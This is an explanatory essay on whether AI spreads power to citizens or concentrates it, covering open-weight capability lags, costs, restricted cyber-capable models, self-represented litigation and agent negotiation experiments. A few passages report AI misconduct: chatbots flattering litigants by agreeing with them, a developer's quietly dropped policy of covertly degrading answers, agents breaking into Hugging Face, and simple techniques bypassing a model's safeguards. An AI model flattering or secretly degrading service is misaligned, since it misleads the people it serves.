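# Will AI empower ordinary citizens or entrench governments and corporations?

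## What each side claims, and what counts as power

Technologists, campaigners and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether artificial intelligence will spread power among ordinary people or gather it in governments and large firms. Optimists expect everyone to soon have the kind of lawyer, tutor and adviser that only the rich could afford. Pessimists expect the owners of the best systems to use them to sort, watch and outbargain everybody else. Some people fear wide access more than concentrated power, and would put the most advanced AI under a single authority.

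A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, on the developer's terms, while anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on their own hardware. Training and running either kind takes compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as negotiating or filing documents, rather than only answering questions.

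In a hypothetical rent dispute, a company with several thousand flats wants to raise a tenant's rent by 15%. An AI model explains the local law to the tenant and drafts an excellent letter of protest. The company's own AI agent replies within minutes. The tenant's bargaining position has barely changed, because the company can still decline to renew the lease, ten other people want the flat, and the tenant has to live somewhere.

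Now suppose the dispute is over deposits instead. The company wrongly keeps $1,000 from each of 200 departing tenants a year, and only 10 contest it and win, so the company keeps $190,000. If AI models help 150 tenants contest it and win, the company keeps $50,000 and has to answer 150 claims, so it probably gives up the practice.

The tenant made an absolute gain in both disputes, because they could now do something they couldn't do before. Relative power is the ability to resist an institution or influence what it does, and the tenant gained it only in the deposit dispute. There the company had relied on tenants not knowing their rights or not having time to enforce them. In the rent dispute it relied on owning the flat, which a letter could not change. So better tools for everyone can shift power, but whether they do depends on what made the stronger party strong.

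Influence also includes a say over which choices exist. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) says people can have a good deal of freedom to choose among the options on a screen but very little influence over who puts them there. Daly, who has a stake in the matter because he or she runs a decentralised-infrastructure project, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which reports that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. Daly proposes that before signing an AI contract, a school board or public agency should publish in plain language what data the system needs and who can suspend it, and then explain which public objections changed the terms.

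### The case for spreading AI widely

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) promised every child an AI tutor and every adult an assistant, coach and adviser, all of them "infinitely patient" and "infinitely knowledgeable". He argues that the owner of a technology earns more by selling it to all eight billion people than by hoarding it. His example is the carmaker Tesla, which planned to sell an expensive sports car, use the money to build an affordable car, and then build an even cheaper one. Competition also pushes prices down, and in 2023 Microsoft and Google were already offering AI chatbots for free. He concludes that customers end up with most of the value.

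Andreessen's condition for this is that the companies face a free market. He fears that regulation will lead to concentration. In his account, sincere reformers, whom he calls "Baptists" after the campaigners for Prohibition, ask for safety rules, and "bootleggers", the firms that would profit from a protected market, make sure the rules keep newcomers out. He therefore demands that open-source AI face no regulatory barriers. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the outcome.

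This is a fairly strong argument about prices, but it does much less to show that customers gain relative power. Andreessen lists search engines among the technologies that reached everybody, and they did, yet the US Justice Department later proved in court that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. Billions of people got a useful free product while one company controlled the market. Andreessen also expects chief executives and government officials to have the same AI assistants as everyone else, and thinks their improved decisions may matter most of all, so ordinary people may not gain power relative to them.

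Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, wants AI spread widely but does not trust the market to do it safely. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) sets out his programme, whose name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means that he would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, rather than technology in general.

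Buterin links decentralisation to defence because small self-governing communities can survive next to large ones where defending oneself is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland. Where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules. He rejects undirected acceleration, even the kind that puts powerful AI in everyone's hands, because it could end up concentrating power. If the tools favour attackers, either somebody eventually causes a catastrophe, or somebody offers protection from one and stays in power permanently. Undirected acceleration also doesn't address the possibility that humans as a whole lose power to AI systems.

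Buterin illustrates the alternative with an imagined pandemic in 2042. People carry pocket air testers that receive an update for the new virus within a day, and anyone with ordinary medical equipment can follow open instructions for making a vaccine. A personal AI running on its owner's device recommends well-ventilated restaurants. Filtered air prevents much of the spread, and the outbreak ends once 60% of people follow simple precautions.

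Buterin's programme is attractive, but it relies on technologies whose defensive use is obvious, such as air filters and open vaccines. A general-purpose AI model is harder to classify, because skill at finding software flaws helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them. Buterin thinks the best objection to his programme is that there may not be enough time. Some AI safety researchers expect AI to match human abilities within about three years, and expect superintelligence, AI far beyond any human's abilities, about three years after that. On that view, the defensive technologies would arrive too late. Speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow dangerous ones.

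In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), Buterin argues that large organisations keep growing because size brings advantages that compound. Clumsiness and the loss of ideas and staff to rivals used to limit that growth. Automation reduces the clumsiness, and proprietary technology reduces the leaks, because a company can let millions of people use a product while keeping the power to inspect and change it. Buterin proposes forcing ideas and technology to spread more widely, for instance through common technical standards, limits on non-compete agreements, and tools that work with a company's product with or without its consent. If he is right, a free account on a closed model is a poor substitute for an open-weight model, however good the answers are, because the developer can change the terms at any time.

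### AI as corporate power

Andreessen thinks the danger is government protection of big firms. Critics on the left think these firms can hold power without that protection. The fullest statement of their view is *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025), written for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group.

Part of the question is who builds AI. From around 2012, researchers found that they could greatly improve models by applying more data and compute to existing methods. The companies that already had both pulled ahead, hired the talent and came to dominate the leading research conferences. (This account draws on work by Meredith Whittaker, and by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson.) Newcomers appeared, but they needed money and data centres, so OpenAI took backing from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. If size itself decides who wins, removing regulation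 will not produce the open competition that Andreessen wants.

The other, more original part concerns who uses AI on whom. "AI is predominantly used on us, not by us," the AI Now Institute argues. A bank uses it to score a borrower, an employer to rank applicants or set shifts, and an immigration agency to select a target. In each case the institution chose the system, and the person affected may not know it exists, let alone be able to contest the result. Having a chatbot on their phone does not change this. In the tenant's case, the equivalent would be a score that keeps an application from reaching a human, so the tenant would have no letter to answer.

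The report's evidence is more than a decade of cases of harm, enough to establish a worrying pattern. It cannot support the conclusion that AI consistently makes ordinary people's lives worse, because nobody counted the people it helped, and much of the record predates individuals having capable models of their own. Parts of the report are also dated. Brennan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that no profitable uses were in sight and that the systems often failed at basic tasks. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026, breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced industry insiders that superintelligence was imminent. The complaint about power does not depend on the technology being bad, though, since a landlord's scoring system that works is, if anything, harder to fight than one that makes embarrassing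 mistakes.

These critics therefore call for organising rather than better access. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-director Amba Kak concedes that the institute had concentrated on government policy. She argues that policy will fail unless people build power from below, starting with the ways AI affects their material lives.

### The case for centralising it

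Buterin and AI Now both treat concentration as the danger. Some people who worry about catastrophe think the danger is too many people holding the technology, and their best argument is simple arithmetic. Suppose that advanced AI lets its holder cause a global disaster, and that each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so, through malice or by accident. With 10 independent holders, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. With 1,000 holders, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. These numbers are invented, but when one failure is enough to cause a disaster, each additional holder raises the risk, even if nearly all of them are careful. Competition raises it further, because a developer who stops to test falls behind one who doesn't.

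In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier imagined how far enforcement might have to go if devastating technologies were cheap. In his scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret.

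Buterin replies that central authorities are often the source of the risk, and cites Covid as an example. Governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, which may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and coercive rules produced a lasting political backlash. The origin of the virus remains in dispute, so his most serious charge is also the least certain. He has a stronger point about militaries. He considers them the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and a government that writes safety rules will usually exempt its own military.

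None of this refutes the arithmetic, but it shows that the arithmetic leaves out a risk. A sole holder of advanced AI has no rival able to notice its mistakes or resist its abuses. A 1% yearly chance of an error that others can correct may be better than a smaller chance of an error that nobody can correct.

Buterin would also accept some central control. If he became convinced that legal liability was not enough, he would support a means of cutting the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so the signatories could stop AI but could not monopolise it by switching off only their rivals' chips.

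### What Altman and Amodei say

The people who run the leading companies also say that they want to share power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in OpenAI's *Our principles* that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power "in a decentralized way", and that the company prefers the latter. The document, published in April, proposes giving everyone access to AI, whereas OpenAI's earlier charter stressed a fiduciary duty to humanity (Euronews, 2026). The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* points out that Altman did not offer competing providers as the alternative to concentration. OpenAI could therefore give everyone access and remain at the centre. In November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, partly addressed this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the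 future*. They wrote that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, and that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

That statement came days after a public quarrel. On 25 November 2026 Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Altman had already called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

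Amodei replied the same day, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering free will, and said that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction is reasonable, but it blurs when the task is deciding who receives a loan or a flat. The dispute was also about whether humans or machines should have control, and even if humans keep it, very few of them could hold it.

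### From positions to evidence

Polls show unease about AI's drawbacks more clearly than they show whom people expect to benefit. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 14% were comfortable with one nearby, while 77% worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs. Someone who opposes a data centre can still expect to gain from the AI it runs.

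Evidence about access, use and leverage can help answer the question. Access is about who can get strong AI. Some developers restrict their best models, and open-weight models trail closed ones by a capability lag, the number of months they take to reach the same measured level. Use is about what AI does for someone in a courtroom or a negotiation when the other side has it too. Leverage is what citizens can withhold from those in power: their work, taxes, military service, purchases and votes. Some writers fear an "intelligence curse", in which governments and firms that draw their income from AI lose their reasons to invest in people. AI could help citizens in one of these areas and hurt them in another. A tenant with a model as good as the landlord's might win back every deposit and still have little to bargain with if no employer needs the tenant's work.

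## Who can get and run the strongest AI models

Whether a tenant can have a model as good as the landlord's depends on whether "having" means using, running or training it. Anyone with a phone can use a closed model, which is roughly what Andreessen promised. Buterin's personal AI would require an open-weight model and enough hardware to run it. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. Everyone could therefore use excellent AI even if only a handful of firms trained it.

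### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure the capability lag between open-weight and closed models by giving many models the same tests, then finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were released on 4 November 2026. It scored as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No stronger open model appeared in the following month, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

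The measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones depends a good deal on how researchers treat uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated both models' scores. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, the closed model did not count as significantly better.

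Open models lagged by an average of four months, up from three for January 2023 to October 2025. The rule behind this figure favors open models, since one that loses 94% of the comparisons still counts as level. When Epoch instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag in the same data was six months.

Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points, the open models of 2026 were roughly eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions outsiders can't download, and four to six months behind on public ones. This is probably because developers can train on public questions, or on close imitations of them, and raise a model's score without making it much better at anything else. Part of the difference may also come from how the models are tested. People who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies,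 and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

Everyday use also suggests that public test scores overstate how good open models are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but that their firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable for daily work. But they think open models are catching up faster than before. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model that reasoned at length before answering, and about five to six months to match the first good AI agents.

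Epoch's finding that the average lag grew slightly seems to contradict this because Epoch measures the lag differently. Cloutier and colleagues measure from each breakthrough, when the closed models' lead is widest, while Epoch averages over every day, including long stretches when closed models barely improved. The two agree fairly well for 2026.

Cyber skills are a main reason for restricting models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model released almost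 seven months earlier. AISI is less confident in this result because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of cyber skill or lack of planning. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for a closed model from March, 162 and 165 for two from April, and 171 for the best closed models in October. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

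Epoch's figure is closer to AISI's than it looks, because the two were calculated differently. AISI counted the time between release dates, while Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out since August or earlier. GLM-5.3 was probably four or five months behind when it was released.

| What the tests covered | Date | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
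| General index, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3 months (6 for the best US model) |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Cyber tasks and simulated attacks, AISI | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber index, Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

All of these figures leave out models that developers have finished but not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before the public could use it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, about 114 days passed before the public got a version of it. A comparison of power should include this wait. If a lab holds a model for 114 days and an open model matches it 93 days after release, the lab's staff will have had that level of ability for 207 days, nearly seven months, before anyone could download it.

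A lag also measures only how long ago closed models reached the abilities of the best open model. Nobody can yet know how long open models will take to match today's closed models. AISI makes this point about the large jump in cyber skills in April 2026, which came after the closed models that GLM-5.2 had matched.

### Running a model and training one

Permission to download a model is of limited use to someone whose computer can't hold it. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even if each takes only half a byte, they fill 550 gigabytes, many times the memory of a good gaming graphics card. Smaller models fit, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. So someone who insists on running models only on their own computer is likely to be further behind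 the frontier than the headline figures indicate.

Most people who want the largest open models therefore rent them from a hosting company. Fireworks, one such host, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Renters give up some privacy, but if a host raises its price or bans them, another can offer them exactly the same model. Other companies can offer a closed model only with its developer's consent. AISI adds that organisations with their own hardware can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to particular tasks, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will withdraw it.

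Very few organizations can train a frontier model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski puts the full cost in the billions and says that universities, where much of the underlying research began, are essentially unable to use the best systems built on it.

Developers who follow the leaders need much less computing to train a model of similar ability. Epoch AI estimates that training the open model Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, against roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out five months earlier and scored slightly higher. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but if it is about right, Kimi's developer needed less than a tenth of the computing to get nearly as far.

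Part of the saving probably comes from distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects closed developers to crack down on distillation because they cannot recover their research costs if rivals copy each model within six months. Open-weight models might then fall further behind. Their present lag partly reflects how freely closed developers have sold access, so it could change.

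Ownership of computing power is more concentrated than access to models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified, and China 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. These figures are rough because the data covered only 10–20% of the world total, and they predate the large amount of construction in 2026. Also in 2025, University of Oxford researchers found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, so users elsewhere have to rent them from abroad.

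In *All Watched Over*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, compares AI today to computers in the 1960s. Computers then were huge machines that many on the left associated with the military, until hobbyists helped make them small and personal. Barak wants a similar result for AI and says that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence. He admits that the technology is currently moving the other way, because models become more intelligent with more compute, data and power. The personal computer spread because a small machine became good enough for most purposes. Small AI models may spread for the same reason, but their owners will still face institutions that can afford the large ones.

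### What access costs

The price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. AISI compared the cost of open and closed models on tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which cost $0.28. The saving was much smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and the open model GLM-5.2, at $6.12. These were list prices, and the open models were some months newer, so the savings reflect their later release as well as their openness.

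Leicht argues that a model as good as today's best will be cheap next year, but next year's best model won't be, and that people competing with one another need the best. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice the price of its next most capable model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 and $40 for the November version. The price fell by 20% in five months while the model improved, which suggests that Leicht's rule has exceptions.

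The difference hardly matters for a single letter. If the tenant gives Fable 5.2 a lease and some local law totaling 20,000 tokens, and the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and drafts, the bill is $0.16 plus $0.80, or $0.96. Cost matters more when a task runs for hours or needs thousands of copies working at once. One of AISI's simulated attacks used up to 100 million tokens and cost about $85 with either Opus model. A large company can pay for a thousand such runs, but most individuals can't, even though the list prices are the same for both.

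Leicht also expects outright shortages. Unlike conventional software, which costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, a frontier model takes up scarce chips for each additional user. If chips run short, developers have to choose whom to serve, and governments may want them to serve domestic firms first.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Security concerns have already led developers to choose who can use their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic expected other models to acquire the same skill, so it gave trusted defenders a head start through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

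Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to vetted partners who already had the preview (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, both are the same underlying model. Fable passes certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, while Mythos lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic said early data showed no handover in at least 95% of Fable sessions, though it admitted that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests.

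The terms in Anthropic's November announcement are similar. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. This is an improvement on a hand-picked list of partners because organisations Anthropic hadn't thought of can now apply, though the company still judges the applications.

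The head start was short. By September, Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 a comparable threat, and in their simulated tests simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but an independent report in Epoch AI's collection found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

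A short capability lag gives people strong AI that no company can take back, but it also gives defenders less time to repair software before attackers get the same tools. Developers also can't recall a downloaded model when something goes wrong.

Advocates of open weights answer that defenders can download the models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

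Papadatos has the stronger argument where repairs are slow. But it concerns particular dangerous skills, and gives little reason to stop people from using models on their own machines to draft letters or explain leases. Amodei has taken a fairly moderate position. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but that all powerful models need testing.

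Konwinski accepts that the dangers are real but objects to who decides what to do about them. Anthropic had a policy that allowed it to worsen its model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system, without telling them. It reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company assumed it had the right to make that choice.

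## What a personal AI lawyer, adviser or agent does for its user

A strong model empowers its user only if it changes what happens to them. Courts are the best place to look for evidence of this, because they record who sued, who had a lawyer and how each case ended.

### Going to court without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved a litigant without a lawyer ("pro se"), but in the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers barely changed, which suggests that most of the extra litigants would otherwise have stayed out of court.

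The increase came mainly in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and there was hardly any in patent cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 36 of the 200 (18%) from early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and probably overrepresents them, so the share among self-represented people could well be higher.

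Courts have more to read as a result. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, so most of the increase came from there being more cases. Cases with lawyers also produced 23% more entries each.

The clearest example of a shift in power comes from Vermont. Immigrants who have waited years for a decision on their applications can ask a federal court to order the government to decide. From 2023, online groups shared instructions for filing these requests in Vermont without a lawyer. One guide's author had Microsoft's Copilot write the petition, then recommended paying a lawyer $150 to polish it. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. Like the company that kept its tenants' deposits, the immigration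 agency could probably delay partly because few people could afford to object.

Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same national rise in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings. The share of cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by 3 points a year afterwards.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI caused the rise. It argues that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that growing household debt could explain it. The self-represented share did rise from 12.5% in 2021 to 14.1% in 2022 in the case-level records, which give somewhat higher shares than the courts' published counts. But it had also been 14.1% in 2019, so this looks like a recovery from the pandemic, which weakens the argument about timing.

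A bigger problem with the hardship explanation is that people who fall behind on debts get sued, so hardship should produce more self-represented defendants. Their number fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. Cohen-Sasson also found that the proportion of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Georgetown Law says the Trump administration also cut back the federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. That may have contributed in 2025, but the share had already risen by three points in fiscal 2024.

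Georgetown Law is also right that AI detectors make mistakes and disproportionately flag people writing in a second language. The rate of one false alarm in 800 is reassuring mostly for lawyers' prose. If the detector misses AI text that someone has paraphrased, the 18% figure is too low. AI is probably the main cause of the surge, but everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group to prove it.

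What the newcomers got out of it is less clear. Shah and Levy give these outcomes for self-represented cases that closed within 180 days:

| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law stresses that people lost less often and settled more often, but it leaves out the dismissals. Dismissals and losses together fell from about 79% to 76%, a slight improvement if the settlements were worth having, and some settlements are worth very little. Shah and Levy treat the outcomes as essentially unchanged, which seems fair.

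When more people sue, more people benefit, even if their odds of success stay the same. Settlements in these quick cases rose from roughly 390 per quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500.

Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers for signs of AI drafting, such as sentences of even length and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints written after ChatGPT's release without a court form, those flagged for these signs cited more law, at 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 for the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the flagged complaints did not have a higher win rate.

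This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse, because people will file weaker complaints when writing one takes an evening instead of a month. Cohen-Sasson also suspects that chatbots encourage users by agreeing with them, where a lawyer might have told them to drop the case. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that Nan Zhong, who approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities with AI's help, has partly defeated a motion to dismiss. In the same article, a defence lawyer describes another plaintiff who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently drafted by AI, and had her whole case thrown out. He thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

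Most disputes like the tenant's go to state and local courts rather than federal ones. State and local courts handle over 90% of US civil cases, and the ordinary person there is often the one being sued. Georgetown Law reports evidence that companies are using AI to file cases in state courts, particularly to collect debts. A handful of companies bring most of the predatory debt suits, and they count on winning by default when the defendant doesn't respond. AI could help defendants write a response, but only if they read the court papers. In federal court, at least, AI has so far led to more plaintiffs but not more defendants.

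### Who may give legal advice

US states generally let only licensed lawyers practise law, and a lawsuit in Illinois may show whether chatbots break that rule. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. When she wanted to reopen it a year later, her lawyer told her she had signed away the right. The insurer, Nippon Life, alleges that ChatGPT then helped her try anyway and file dozens of meritless motions. According to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, Nippon is suing OpenAI for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

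In its case against OpenAI, Nippon relied on a mid-1800s law written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that Illinois also has a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, which looks like the obvious one to use. The case was still pending in October.

Defenders of licensing say it protects the public from abuse and fraud, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) applies that argument to this case. Reformers reply that vague rules scare off useful services. Thomson Reuters quotes Colin Rule, who runs an online dispute resolution company and abandoned a market after one letter from a state bar.

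Governments differ in how they regulate AI legal services. New York legislators are considering a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, while *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (Berman, 2026) describes a more permissive approach. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales approved an AI-based law firm in 2025, and *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports the firm's first success before a judge.

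A ban on AI legal advice would mainly hurt people who don't have a lawyer. The landlord's lawyers could keep using the same models because they are licensed, while the tenant would again have to write the letter without help. The English approach seems better because it keeps the service available and gives clients a regulated firm to complain about.

### When both sides have an agent

In court cases, AI mostly drafts documents. An AI agent that bargains for its user may face another agent, which raises the question of how much the better agent gains. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then haggled over more than 500 real items without consulting anyone.

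Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and in that run the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

A Haiku agent sold an employee's broken folding bike for $38. In another run, an agent using Opus, a stronger model, sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65, which earned the seller $27 more at the buyer's expense.

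Most differences were smaller. An Opus agent got $2.68 more on average when selling a given item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was $20.05, so sellers gained about 13% and buyers about 12%. If the two effects add up, giving both people the stronger model raises the price by only $0.23. The price advantage therefore comes from having a better agent than the other person, and it nearly disappears once everyone upgrades. But Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which can benefit both sides.

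People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. They rated their deals 4.06 on average, where 4 meant fair to both parties, and Opus users rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what they had bought and sold with Opus and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The participants were colleagues trading ping-pong balls, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the stronger model, but people would probably be no better at spotting a bad deal on insurance.

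Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, complicate the idea that the smarter agent wins. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer, who knows how well a product will sell, bargains with a seller who doesn't. The table shows the buyer's share of the profit when each side uses either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or the weaker GPT-5-mini:

| | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
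| Seller uses GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| Seller uses GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

Buyers do better when both sides use the weaker model than when both use the stronger one, GPT-5.2, but only because the weaker model is a poor seller. A buyer gains by switching to GPT-5.2, whichever model the seller uses.

The pattern does not hold between models from different developers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is highly capable, but as a seller it kept only 21% of the profit against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 34% against GPT-5.2. Someone choosing an agent by its general test scores would not have expected this.

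Patience mattered more than either the model or its developer. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each side with each round. In the OpenAI pairings, buyers got about 67% of the profit when the seller was in more of a hurry, and about 26% when the buyer was. The tenant in the rent dispute is in the hurried buyer's position, since a person whose lease is ending can't wait. The tenant could tell an agent to act patient, and Liang and Xu found that choosing this setting well improves the result. But in their experiment each agent knew the other's stated patience, whereas a landlord has no reason to believe a tenant's bluff.

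A weak AI agent can leave its user worse off than having no agent at all. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the best. Nearly all of these failures came from two older models that don't reason before answering, so the risk should shrink as even cheap models improve.

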